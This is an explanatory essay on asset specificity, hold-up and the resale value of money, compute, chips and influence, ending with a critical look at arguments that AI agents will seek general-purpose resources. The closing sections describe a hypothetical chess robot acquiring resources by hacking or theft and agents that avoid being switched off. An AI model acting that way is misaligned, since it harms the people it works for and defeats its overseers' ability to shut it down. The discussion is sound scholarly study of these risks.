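Suppose a housebuilder wants frames in a pattern that nobody else uses. Ten joiners compete for the work, and the winner agrees a price that will bring her £21,000 above her running costs over the life of the £20,000 machine she must buy. Before she buys it, she would refuse any offer that brought her less than £20,000. Once she owns it, she could sell it for only £6,000, so she would accept £10,000 rather than lose the order. The builder can then demand a lower price, which economists call hold-up. He can take up to £15,000 from her before she would do better to sell the machine, though she needs £14,000 of that to recover what she paid for it.

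The builder may be vulnerable too. The other nine joiners do not have the machine, and if his roofers are due next week he cannot wait for one of them to buy it. Williamson treats such dependence on timing as another kind of specificity. He calls the change from many bidders to a few mutually dependent parties the "Fundamental Transformation". It can happen even when the first round of bidding was fully competitive.

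If the joiner foresees the problem, she will ask for a higher price at the start or refuse to buy the machine. Both she and the builder may then lose, since the special machine could have made the frames more cheaply.

### Why the contract leaves gaps

A contract that covered every possible event would prevent hold-up. In a handbook chapter, Steven Tadelis and Williamson explain that asset specificity creates a risk of hold-up only under certain other conditions. The contract must be incomplete, an event it does not cover must occur, the stakes must be high enough to tempt one side to insist on the letter of the agreement, and the courts must be too slow or too poorly informed to fill the gap.

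Williamson thinks most people do what they say most of the time, and that trouble comes when unusual events put a lot of money at stake. He also assumes that people can't foresee everything but can often see that a dispute is likely and prepare for it.

Uncertainty matters in this theory because it can force the two sides to renegotiate. If the builder will order the same frames every month for ten years, a simple contract is enough, however specialised the machine is. But if he may change the design, delay the houses or need twice as many frames, the two of them will have to renegotiate after she has bought the machine.

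### Three ways to invest

Williamson sets out the choice in a simple scheme, with *k* for asset specificity and *s* for safeguards:

- With a general-purpose technology (*k* = 0), neither side depends on the other, and competition protects both.
- With a special-purpose technology and no safeguards (*k* > 0, *s* = 0), the investment is exposed.
- With a special-purpose technology and safeguards (*k* > 0, *s* > 0), the parties pay for protection. This may be a penalty for cancelling, an agreed arbitrator, a right to inspect the other side's accounts or, at the extreme, common ownership.

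Suppose a general machine would earn the joiner 110, and that all the figures here are net of the same purchase cost. A special machine would earn 130 if her relationship with the builder holds and 30 if it breaks down. For a cost of 10, she can obtain a clause that makes him pay her 60 if he leaves, which raises the bad outcome from 30 to 90 before the cost. The protected machine therefore earns her 120 or 80. If *q* is the probability that the relationship holds, the average earnings are:

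- general machine: 110
- special machine without safeguards: 130*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 100*q*
- special machine with safeguards: 120*q* + 80(1 − *q*) = 80 + 40*q*

| Chance that the relationship holds | General | Special, no safeguards | Special, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 120 | 116 |
| 80% | 110 | 110 | 112 |
| 70% | 110 | 100 | 108 |

The general machine is best when *q* is below 0.75, the protected special machine when *q* is between 0.75 and about 0.83, and the unprotected one when *q* is higher. If the joiner starts out confident in the builder but grows doubtful, she should first seek protection, and switch to the general machine only if her doubts grow further.

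A lower *q* also reduces the special machine's average earnings, so this is not purely an effect of risk. To see what risk aversion adds, suppose she has logarithmic utility and no other wealth. She then prefers the protected machine when *q* is between about 0.79 and 0.92. Risk aversion slightly widens the range of *q* in which she chooses the general machine, but it widens the range in which she wants safeguards by about two-thirds.

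The result also depends on the cost of the safeguards. If they cost more than 12, she would not buy them at any value of *q*, and would choose between the general machine and the unprotected special one.

Customers have a reason to offer safeguards without being asked, because safeguards lower the price the joiner needs to charge. At *q* = 0.7, she would need to charge about 14 more in the good outcome for the unprotected machine to be as attractive as the general one, but only about 3 more with safeguards. Williamson draws the same conclusion from his scheme, where suppliers quote lower prices to buyers who reduce the suppliers' risk.

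So uncertainty can lead someone to seek a hold over a partner instead of general-purpose resources. But the hold may be very limited. A cancellation fee entitles the joiner to money if the builder cancels, but gives her no say in how he runs his business. She has a reason to want more control only if a contract cannot protect her well enough.

### When it pays to own the partner

Williamson calls common ownership the "organization form of last resort". It lets one person decide for both sides when plans change. Its main disadvantages are bureaucracy and weaker incentives, since a manager who no longer keeps his business's profits has less reason to run it well.

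An owner might try to avoid these costs by promising to intervene in the acquired business only when that would help. Williamson argues in his Nobel lecture that such a promise is hard to keep. If the joiner buys the glazier's business and promises him its future profits, she still controls its accounts and the price her workshop pays for glass, so she can shift the profits to herself. The glazier also has less reason to look after equipment that now belongs to her.

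Tadelis and Williamson's formal model represents specificity as the probability *k* that no other supplier can step in when something goes wrong, and the incompleteness of the contract as the probability that it will need renegotiating, here written *d*. A simplified version with invented figures shows how the two interact. Suppose that a dispute costs 40 when the joiner and the glazier are separate and 10 when she owns his business, and that ownership costs her another 6 in weaker incentives whatever happens. The expected costs are

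separate: 40*dk*; common ownership: 6 + 10*dk*.

Ownership is cheaper when *dk* is above 0.2. If *k* is 0.8, she should buy the business once the chance of renegotiation is above one quarter. If *k* is 0.1, she should never buy it, even if renegotiation is certain, because she can nearly always find another glazier. More uncertainty therefore makes ownership attractive only when the assets are specific enough.

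Uncertainty about how much glass she will need, and when, raises *d* and favours ownership, but uncertainty about whether customers will still want glazed timber frames may favour staying separate, because an owner would be left with an obsolete business. With *d* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.8, separation costs 16 and ownership costs 10. If there is also a one-in-four chance that new technology will cost the owner another 30, the expected cost of ownership rises to 17.5, and she should keep buying from the glazier.

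### Evidence on ownership

Williamson reports in his Nobel lecture that researchers had carried out more than 800 tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, and describes the results as "broadly corroborative". He is judging his own theory, and the number of tests doesn't measure the size of the effects. But even *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration*, which questions the theory, acknowledges many studies in which greater specificity goes with more integration.

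Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, describes Thomas Palay's study of the railway equipment that carried auto parts in the United States. Any car manufacturer could use the extra-large rail cars without loss of value, but the racks that held the parts in place suited only one manufacturer. The railways owned both at first. Problems developed over the racks, and the manufacturers came to own most of them.

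This evidence is useful because both arrangements involved the same industries and differed mainly in whether another customer could use the equipment. It also suggests that firms may take only as much control as they need, since the manufacturers took over the racks but left the railways to run the trains.

Williamson cites Boeing as a firm that outsourced too much. It contracted out the fuselage of its 787 to Vought, and the work required specific investments and a long series of adjustments. After serious delays, Boeing took over the fuselage operation in 2009. The case fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because Williamson chose it after the result was known.

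### What specialised equipment is worth elsewhere

The theory matters more if specialised assets lose much of their value when they are resold. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) studied equipment from three aerospace plants in southern California that were closing after the Cold War. They estimated that, after allowing for age, the equipment sold for 28 cents on average per dollar of replacement cost. Even machine tools, which have a relatively good second-hand market, sold for less than 40 cents.

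One of Ramey and Shapiro's examples is a wind tunnel that could produce winds of up to 270 miles per hour. Its new owner rented it to bicycle-helmet designers and to architects studying the air flow between buildings. Most of these customers needed only low speeds, so the high speeds that had made the tunnel valuable to an aircraft company were worth nothing to them. Ramey and Shapiro also cite a newspaper report of a machine for cutting large pieces of fuselage or wing that had cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500.

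Other aerospace firms bought about a quarter of the equipment, roughly 30 times the industry's share of American spending on new equipment. They also paid more than outsiders, as expected if the equipment was specific to the industry. But the losses probably overstate specificity in normal times, because many aerospace plants had closed by then and the firms with the most use for the equipment had less reason to buy it. The price estimates are also based on 129 lots from one plant, although these made up more than half the value of the plant's sales.

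When an American firm reorganises in bankruptcy, it must estimate how much it would get if it closed and sold its assets separately. *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2020) compares these estimates, from 2000 to 2016 and across nearly 50 industries, with the assets' cost after depreciation. Property, plant and equipment would recover 35% of that cost on average, ranging from nearly 70% in transportation to less than 10% in some services. The joiner's machine, at 30%, would be fairly typical.

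These figures are appraisers' estimates for firms in trouble, not sale prices. But Kermani and Ma checked them against several other sources, and their 32% figure for aerospace manufacturing equipment is close to Ramey and Shapiro's result.

Assets keep more of their value if they are easy to move, last a long time and need little customisation. These three physical features account for about 40% of the variation between industries in how much value assets keep. By extrapolation, Kermani and Ma estimate that an asset with no transport cost, depreciation or customisation would keep its full value. Money in the bank is close to being such an asset, unlike most productive equipment, which is far from it.

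Firms sometimes pay more for adaptable equipment. Ramey and Shapiro visited a car assembly plant whose managers said they had spent an extra 10% or 15% on machine tools that were easy to reconfigure. This is one firm's account, but it suggests how much extra a business may pay for adaptability.

### Investment when uncertainty rises

If a firm may have to sell its equipment at a large loss, a rise in uncertainty gives it a stronger reason to delay investing. Kim and Kung (2013), in *Asset Redeployability, Economic Uncertainty, and Corporate Investment*, tested this around four shocks: the first Gulf War, the Russian debt default of 1998, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They measured the redeployability of each type of asset by how many industries used it, then averaged these scores for each industry, weighting them by what its firms bought.

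After a typical shock, firms in an industry whose assets were one standard deviation less redeployable cut quarterly investment by a further 0.13% of total assets, or about 14% of the median firm's investment rate. Investment in less redeployable assets recovered faster when uncertainty fell, which suggests that firms had postponed some purchases rather than abandoned them. This fits the earlier argument that waiting is worthwhile when one expects to learn something before committing.

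*The Asset Redeployability Channel* (Kim and Kung 2017), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern with measures that also account for how usable assets are within an industry. Within-industry use matters for assets such as aircraft. The original measure ranked air transport among the least redeployable industries because few industries use aircraft, but one airline can sell a plane to another, and transportation has the highest recovery rates in Kermani and Ma's data.

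Kermani and Ma nevertheless reach a similar conclusion about investment. They find that uncertainty reduces spending on plant and equipment more in industries where these assets have lower recovery rates, and estimate that the effect would be about zero at a recovery rate of 100%. Uncertainty also reduces inventories more where inventories have lower recovery rates. Having equipment that is hard to resell does not lead an industry to cut its inventories more, so a general weakness of the industry is less likely to explain the results.

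Resale also depends on whether other firms can afford to buy. In a 2013 draft, Kim and Kung find that the number of industries using an asset matters more when firms in the owner's industry are short of funds. Kermani and Ma find that economic conditions affect recovery rates most when assets are not customised to one firm. A standard lorry may be easy to sell in an ordinary year but much harder in a slump, when many haulage firms want to sell at once. Equipment that suits only one factory is hard to sell in either case.

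These studies are good evidence that uncertainty discourages investment in specific assets. But they measure spending on equipment and inventories, so they do not show whether firms keep the money they don't invest as cash, return it to shareholders or use it to buy their suppliers.

### When specificity favours staying separate

*Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* argues that greater specificity can weaken the case for ownership, because a supplier with good outside options may put effort into improving those options instead of serving his current customer.

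Suppose the glazier has a spare month. He can adapt his workshop to the joiner's frames, which would add 10 to their joint earnings. Or he can make his products more attractive to other customers, which would improve his best outside offer but add nothing to their joint earnings. If they split the gains from working together equally, his income is half their joint earnings plus half his outside offer, so adapting to her frames brings him 5.

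If the glazier's assets are fairly general, a month spent courting other customers might raise his outside offer by 14 and his income by 7. He will spend the month that way, although it adds nothing to what he and the joiner earn together. If his assets are highly specific, the same month might raise his outside offer by only 4 and his income by 2, so he will do the work she needs. In this example, buying from an independent glazier works better when his assets are more specific. The joiner would have most reason to buy his business if his assets were moderately specific, because he would depend on her enough for disputes to be costly but still find it worthwhile to court other customers.

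The theory's best-known example is also disputed. The economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian used asset specificity to explain why General Motors acquired Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. Coase doubted this explanation because he had studied the industry in the 1930s and knew that A. O. Smith supplied frames to the major car manufacturers under contract. He thought that if specificity had forced General Motors to buy its body supplier, it should have forced the company to buy its frame supplier too.

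Williamson replied in 1988 that the two products probably differed. Like Klein, he conjectured that making body panels required more investment for a single customer than making frames, especially when the body plant stood next to a General Motors assembly plant. He added that A. O. Smith's contract might have contained safeguards that made ownership unnecessary.

Either point could be right, but together they make the theory hard to refute. Its defenders can say that specificity was high if a firm buys its supplier, and that specificity was lower or the contract was good enough if it doesn't. A convincing test needs a measure of specificity that doesn't depend on what the firm decided, as in Palay's comparison of rail cars and racks. The Fisher Body case probably illustrates the theory better than it supports it.

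### When specific assets become general

*The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies* (Harada, 2026) considers how investments made for one purpose can produce knowledge that is useful for many. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads across industries and leads to further inventions. A machine may remain specific to its original purpose even though what its makers learned from it can be used elsewhere.

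Harada's main historical example, from the economist Nathan Rosenberg, is the American machine-tool industry. Textile firms first developed machine tools in-house. As the tools proved useful elsewhere, independent producers emerged and sold them to other industries.

In Harada's model, a firm accumulates specialised capital for one relationship. It keeps all the revenue from that capital under common ownership, but only a share under a market arrangement. If the stock of capital passes a threshold, the knowledge behind it becomes useful elsewhere and brings in extra income. A firm that does not foresee this is more likely to reach the threshold under common ownership, because keeping all the revenue makes it invest more. It may therefore acquire general-purpose knowledge without trying to.

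Harada reaches a different conclusion for firms that do foresee the new uses. He argues that if the gains are large enough, a market arrangement may be worth more to the firm because it lets knowledge spread and combine with other firms' work. This is plausible, but his equations do not show it. In them, a given stock of capital earns the firm the same extra income under either arrangement, so the market arrangement can be worth more only if the firm has invested so much that its original business loses money and its partner bears part of the loss. He has not tested the model on data, so the history is better support for this part of his argument.

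Harada also discusses a 1997 fire that shut down an Aisin plant supplying Toyota with an essential brake valve. More than 60 firms, some with no previous ties to Toyota, quickly refitted their production to make the valve from Aisin's blueprints, with no guarantee of payment. Harada sees this as a sign that long-term relationships between firms encourage innovation, though the firms may also have hoped for future orders. In either case, Toyota could replace its supplier quickly because other firms could adapt their skills and equipment to a new product, and because Aisin's knowledge was in a form they could use.

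## How general-purpose money, compute and influence are

So far the joiner's bank balance has stood for general-purpose resources and her window-frame machine for specific ones. Many resources are general in some ways and specific in others, so it helps to apply six separate tests:

- Range of uses: how many different ends the resource can serve.
- Cost of conversion: how much value its owner loses in turning it to a new end.
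- Speed: how long the change takes.
- How well it keeps: how much is left if the owner waits before using it.
- Security of possession: how easily someone else can take it or block its use.
- Dependence on acceptance: how far its usefulness depends on other people's willingness to take it or cooperate.

Tobin's and Kreps's models assume the last two. Tobin's investor can always spend her cash, and Kreps's diner always gets the dish she orders.

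### Money

Money does very well on the first three tests. The joiner can spend her £30,000 on timber, wages or a holiday, and a bank transfer takes seconds and costs almost nothing. If she bought the frame machine and then wanted her money back, she would lose far more than a transfer fee.

Money can buy only what other people are willing and allowed to sell. The joiner can't legally buy a vote or a court judgment, and the glazier may refuse to sell his business at any price she could pay. Governments can further restrict what people can buy without reducing anyone's bank balance. When Britain rationed clothes from 1941, shoppers needed coupons as well as cash, so a rich man who had used up his coupons could not lawfully buy a coat. People could buy some clothes without coupons on the black market, but at higher prices and with a risk of prosecution.

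Sanctions can stop an owner from spending her money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, nearly half the total. Russia still owned these reserves but couldn't spend them, though it could use the gold in its own vaults. Most modern money is a claim on a bank, so its owner can spend it only if the bank and the governments with power over it allow her to.

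How well money holds its value depends on inflation. At 2% a year, cash loses about 18% of its purchasing power in ten years, and at 10% it loses about 61%. People may still use money for payments at these rates, since they lose little if they spend their wages within a week. In the German inflation of 1923, however, people hurried to spend their wages the same day, and many sellers preferred goods or foreign currency. Banknotes are almost worthless if nobody will accept them, unlike a machine for cutting window frames, which its owner can still use if nobody will buy it.

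### Computing time by the hour

Compute has many uses, including weather forecasting, film effects, drug design and training AI systems, but its owner has to sell it for money before she can use it to pay wages. The market now centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, especially Nvidia's. Customers can rent time on GPUs, buy them or build a whole data centre.

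Renting is the most flexible of these, because a customer can stop paying when a project fails. But GPU hours aren't interchangeable. Providers sell GPUs by time, while programs use memory, data transfer and arithmetic in very different proportions. *Agora* (2025) found that, on the same hardware and at the same hourly price, one program can use up to 45 times as much of a single resource as another. The same model of chip also performs differently from one provider to another. The news outlet Transformer reports that the data company Silicon Data found performance differences of up to 38% between rented Nvidia GPUs in real conditions.

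Prices vary even more than performance. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists rents for one Nvidia chip, the H100, from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies. Some of the difference presumably pays for reliability, support and faster connections between chips. But if the market were as liquid as the wheat or currency markets, sellers could not charge almost nine times as much as their competitors for much the same thing.

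Rents can also change quickly. The investor Tunguz reports that the spot price of the newer B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in the spring of 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, compares median advertised rents in October 2024 and November 2026:

| Chips first released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
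|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 an hour | $5.45 an hour |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier ("legacy") | $1.77 | $1.06 |

Expensive new models joining the listings probably explain part of the rise in the top row. Even so, prices rose overall while the oldest chips became cheaper to rent, so someone who expects to need compute later can't assume it will cost less.

*A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats computing capacity as a good that nobody can store, since an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. A customer can reserve future hours, but she then depends on the supplier to avoid bankruptcy and to remain willing to serve her. The consultancy BCG notes that when compute became scarce, AI providers limited customers' usage or slowed the service instead of raising prices.

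### Chips

An owner of chips decides what runs on them and doesn't have to worry about a supplier cutting her off. GPUs do well on two of the three physical features that Kermani and Ma found to preserve value, because they are easy to move and Nvidia sells the same models to many customers. They do badly on the third, durability, mainly because better chips keep appearing. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers what buyers will pay for the old one.

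*DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia chips. By March 2026 the A100, released in May 2020, had fallen to $1,900, a loss of 84%. The V100, which it dates to May 2018, had fallen to $60, a loss of over 99%. The A100 lost about 27% of its value a year. Cash would have kept its value better even with 10% inflation, although the A100's owner could have rented it out in the meantime. These chips still work, and the study used $60 V100s to run a language model with 70 billion parameters.

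Other sources suggest that chips keep more of their value. The trade publication Hashrate Index found refurbished A100s of the same type advertised from about $7,800 in early 2026, four times the eBay figure, though it warns that private sales can be much cheaper. Barkr, which publishes a resale price index, estimates that chips of a given model sold for about 18% more in March 2026 than in July 2024. The estimate relies partly on private data, but a rise is plausible when rents are going up. A shortage can apparently delay depreciation for a year or two, but it did not stop the V100 from losing value.

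Someone who needs cash quickly may have to sell a chip near the bottom of the $1,900 to $7,800 range, so a chip may be valuable without being very liquid.

Accountants have to choose a lifespan for this equipment. IntuitionLabs reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of servers over five or six years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its equipment from six years to five. The A100, at nearly six years old, sold for about 16% of its original price on eBay, so a six-year life doesn't look unreasonable for that chip. The next chip could lose its value sooner if Nvidia's new models improve faster or demand falls.

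Software and law also restrict what an owner can do with her chips. Programs written with Nvidia's own tools usually need reworking before they run well on another maker's chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so an owner cannot always legally sell her chips abroad, even though they are easy to transport.

### Data centres

A data centre combines chips with a building, cooling, network connections and a large supply of electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, takes up less than a square metre and costs about $3 million. The rack needs roughly 120 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes use on average. Its owner can't simply move it to an empty warehouse, because few warehouses have that much power or a way to remove the heat.

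*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a data centre could pay for itself in about a year at the rents that providers advertised in October 2025, with a wide margin of error. The estimate is sensitive to rents. The rack costs about $41,700 per GPU. A GPU rented out at $4.95 an hour for every hour of the year would bring in about $43,400 before electricity and other running costs. At $2.31, the price six weeks earlier, it would bring in about $20,200. Few owners can find customers for every hour, and many have already promised their capacity at lower prices.

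Most of the value of a data centre depends on continued demand for computing at that location. If demand collapsed, the owner could sell the chips for use elsewhere, but the buyers would probably be other computing companies in similar trouble. The aerospace plants that Ramey and Shapiro studied had the same problem. The electricity connection may be the easiest part to repurpose, since a factory might want it.

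### Loans secured on chips

A lender that accepts an asset as security must expect to recover something by seizing it. Friedman's *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset* describes several loans secured on GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023 and $7.5 billion in May 2024, and its competitor Lambda borrowed $500 million in April 2024. CoreWeave's early loans carried interest rates 13 percentage points above a standard benchmark. By early 2025, the margin on the safest GPU-backed bonds was only about 1.1 points.

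These figures overstate the change in lenders' confidence, because the safest bonds are repaid first and CoreWeave's early loans lacked that protection. The lenders' security also includes the rent that customers pay for the chips, so a bank with a claim on a long contract with a large customer can lend even if it expects the chips to resell for little. The loans are good evidence that chips can produce income, but weaker evidence that they are easy to redeploy.

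### Attempts to trade compute like oil

In 2014 the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange tried to create a market in spare computing power. According to The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026), the exchange found it too hard to standardise the chips then in use and too expensive to combine different kinds of cloud capacity. Several exchanges are now trying again with futures, contracts that fix a price in advance.

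In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced contracts on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips, to start on 5 October if regulators approved them. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or about one month's use of a single chip. The buyer receives cash, not computing time. If a company uses one contract to fix a price of $3 an hour and the index rises to $4, it receives $730. But if its own provider has raised the price from $3 to $6, its bill rises by $2,190 and the contract covers only a third of the increase. If no chips are available to rent, the company still receives the $730 but cannot use it to get compute.

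In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission gave its preliminary view that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough to support futures. It noted that most trade happens in private deals at undisclosed prices, and that large suppliers may be able to influence any index. It also mentioned electricity as a precedent, since users can't easily store electricity or compute.

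CME missed its October date. On 23 October its chief executive, Terrence Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). He had complained that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). By 29 October the CFTC had received more than 100 responses, and exchanges were still preparing their contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

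Even with approval, a buyer could hold a contract on a chip that few people still want, because CME plans contracts up to 36 months ahead and *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the time between chip generations at 18 to 24 months. A common unit of compute would help only partly. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a unit equal to one hour on an H100, with fixed conversion rates for other chips, and a Chinese unit based on the number of calculations. *Agora* found that one program mostly needs memory and another mostly needs arithmetic, so a fixed rate can't be right for every customer.

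Rented time on a popular chip is becoming a commodity, although its grades are loosely defined and it can't be stored. The chips themselves are more like aircraft, which many companies in one industry can use but which have little value outside it. A data centre consists mostly of specialised equipment.

### Whether power resembles money

Influence is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not, whether by persuasion, authority or threat. The joiner has some influence over the glazier because she is his largest customer. She could probably persuade him to deliver early, but she could not use the same influence to get planning permission for a bigger workshop.

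The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought political power was much more general than this. In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), he treated it as a medium that circulates through a society as money does through an economy. People once needed money made of gold, but they now accept money of little value in itself because they trust that others will accept it too. Similarly, a government would achieve very little if it had to back every order with force. Most people follow a government's orders because they consider them legitimate, and the government keeps force in reserve, as a bank keeps gold in its vault.

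Parsons extended the comparison to banking. A bank can lend more than it holds in reserve, as long as its customers don't all want their money at once. A government can likewise make more commitments than it could enforce at one time, and may suddenly lose much of its power if people stop trusting it. Where institutions work well, a government can use its power for many purposes, such as building roads, running schools or fighting a war.

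The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that resources for exercising power are much less fungible than money. Power has no common unit and no market where people can trade one kind for another. To say how much power someone has, we must say over whom and in what matters. In Baldwin's example, a country that can deter a nuclear attack will find it hard to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World.

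Robert Art, another political scientist, thought this view underrated military force. In *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996), he accepted that force is less fungible than wealth but argued that it serves many non-military ends. Military protection can create stable conditions for trade and finance. A strong state can also offer protection in return for a concession on another issue.

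Relations between the United States and Saudi Arabia in 1973 and 1974 are a useful test, and Art drew on part of this history himself. In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it had supported Israel in that month's war. American military strength did not prevent the embargo, which lasted until March 1974, or the roughly fourfold rise in oil prices. Saudi Arabia then had far more dollars than it could spend, and the American government wanted to borrow them. The United States offered military equipment and training, and Saudi Arabia bought large amounts of American government debt.

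Art can point out that military power helped achieve a financial aim. But it is unclear how much the military offer added, because American debt was already one of the few investments safe and plentiful enough for the large sums Saudi Arabia was investing. Baldwin's account fits the whole episode better, because the same military strength was useful for one purpose and not for another, even with the same country. Parsons's comparison hardly applies here, since neither government recognised the other's authority to give it orders. It works better inside a state or a large organisation.

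So influence can have a wide range of uses and still be hard to convert. The United States could seek finance from Saudi Arabia in this way because the Saudi government wanted protection, and it would have had to start again with a country that did not. Selling influence for money is also often illegal, as when an official takes a bribe. Influence that depends on a post or a relationship is hard to keep, too. An official loses most of hers when she leaves office, and the joiner loses hers when the glazier finds a larger customer.

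### Goods that people want whatever else they want

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument that some resources are useful for nearly any purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, class or idea of a good life. He argued that they would still want "primary goods", the things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. His list includes rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect, so it covers money and one kind of influence.

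These people expect to learn their aims after choosing the rules, much as the joiner buys a general saw before she sees her orders. The argument depends on the same conditions as hers, in particular that a person can use the goods for her own ends once she knows them.

Adina Schwartz objected in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973) that having more primary goods does not serve every idea of a good life. She imagined a socialist who believes that people fulfil themselves through their work and that a desire for more than modest wealth would interfere with this. This person would have reason to prefer less wealth, so a theory that assumes everyone wants more is not neutral between ways of living.

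Rawls had already said that nobody would have to accept more than she wanted. That answer works for a monk who can give his money away, but less well for someone harmed by living among people who all pursue wealth, because giving up her own share would not change her neighbours. Schwartz is probably right that no quantity of goods suits every possible aim, but income and liberty can still be useful for most of the aims people actually have.

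The dieter is a similar exception to Kreps's first condition. Even for people who would never refuse more money, Rawls's argument does not show how much work, risk or conflict they should accept to get it.

### The six tests compared

The entries below are rough judgements for ordinary conditions. A shortage, a war or a change in the law could alter most of them.

| Test | Money | Rented compute | Chips | Data centre | Influence |
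|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Anything legally for sale | Computing tasks that suit the hardware | Computing, or resale | Mostly computing | Particular people and issues |
| Cost of conversion | Very low | Low for standard tasks | Moderate to high | High | Often high |
| Speed | Seconds to days | Minutes, if capacity is free | Days to weeks | Months to years | Quick within an organisation, slow outside it |
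| How well it keeps | Well when inflation is low | Not at all | Poorly, except in a shortage | Building well, chips poorly | Poorly if tied to a post or relationship |
| Security of possession | Banks and governments can freeze it | Provider can restrict it | Fairly secure, but subject to trade law | Hard to move or hide | Others can withdraw it |
| Dependence on acceptance | Almost total | High | Moderate | High | Almost total |

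## The argument that AI agents will acquire general-purpose resources

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an article on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Nothing in the goal of playing good chess rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. According to the article, such a system would also prefer to get resources sooner, because it could use them for longer and stop others from using them.

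Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with goals will choose the actions it believes most likely to achieve them. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected them in almost any advanced AI unless someone counteracted them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) kept this idea but disliked the term "drive". He pointed out that filing a tax return helps many people with many of their goals, but we would not say they have a drive to do it. He preferred to speak of convergent instrumental goals, which are useful as means to a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake).

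Applied to resources, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. For a wide range of final goals, and in a wide range of situations, having more general-purpose resources makes success more likely.
3. An intelligent agent tends to pursue whatever makes its success more likely.
4. So AI agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to pursue general-purpose resources, unless something counteracts the tendency.

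Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a very intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, so we cannot assume that intelligence will bring moderation or kindness. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Most of the dispute is about the second and third premises.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

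None of the premises requires the agent to be uncertain about anything. The chess robot could know its goal perfectly, foresee every consequence of its actions, and still play better with more computing power. The people making the prediction are the ones who don't know which goal the agent will have. Precautionary saving, liquidity preference and the value of flexibility, by contrast, all depend on the agent's own uncertainty about its future circumstances or wants.

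An agent's uncertainty about its own future tastes is easy to confuse with an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, because the same mathematics can describe both. Kreps's formula calculates the value of a menu by averaging over the tastes that a diner might turn out to have. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can average over its possible goals in the same way, and larger menus will again get higher values. But an agent that knows its own goal has no reason to take that average.

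The joiner's three tools show how much this matters. Suppose a tool dealer knows that the joiner will make only frames or only kitchens next year, but not which. The general saw would earn the joiner 7 on average across the two possibilities, and either special machine would earn her 5, so the dealer may expect her to buy the saw. But if the joiner already knows what she will make, she will buy the special machine for that work and earn 10, so she won't buy the saw in either case.

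So when we don't know an agent's goals, we may have a reason to expect it to want more resources, but not to expect it to keep them in a general form. A chess robot with £30,000 and a settled plan should spend the money on hardware and tutors. It has a reason to keep some in the bank only if it is still unsure what it will need or expects a better opportunity later.

Most theorists who have formalised the argument represent an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals. They draw the goals at random and ask what an agent with those goals would choose. Their models may include chance events, but the results do not depend on the agent's future becoming riskier.

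### Theorems about particular environments

The earlier theorems assume a good deal about the agent's surroundings. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. The paper considers what would happen if the same rewards were reassigned among the states, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. If the paths opened by one choice include a relabelled copy of the paths opened by another, then under certain conditions the first choice is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second.

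The argument bears on whether an agent would let people switch it off. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can stay in any of three places, and it cares only about where it ends up. If we assign four different rewards to these four final states in every possible order, the agent does best by entering the room in three quarters of the orderings. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

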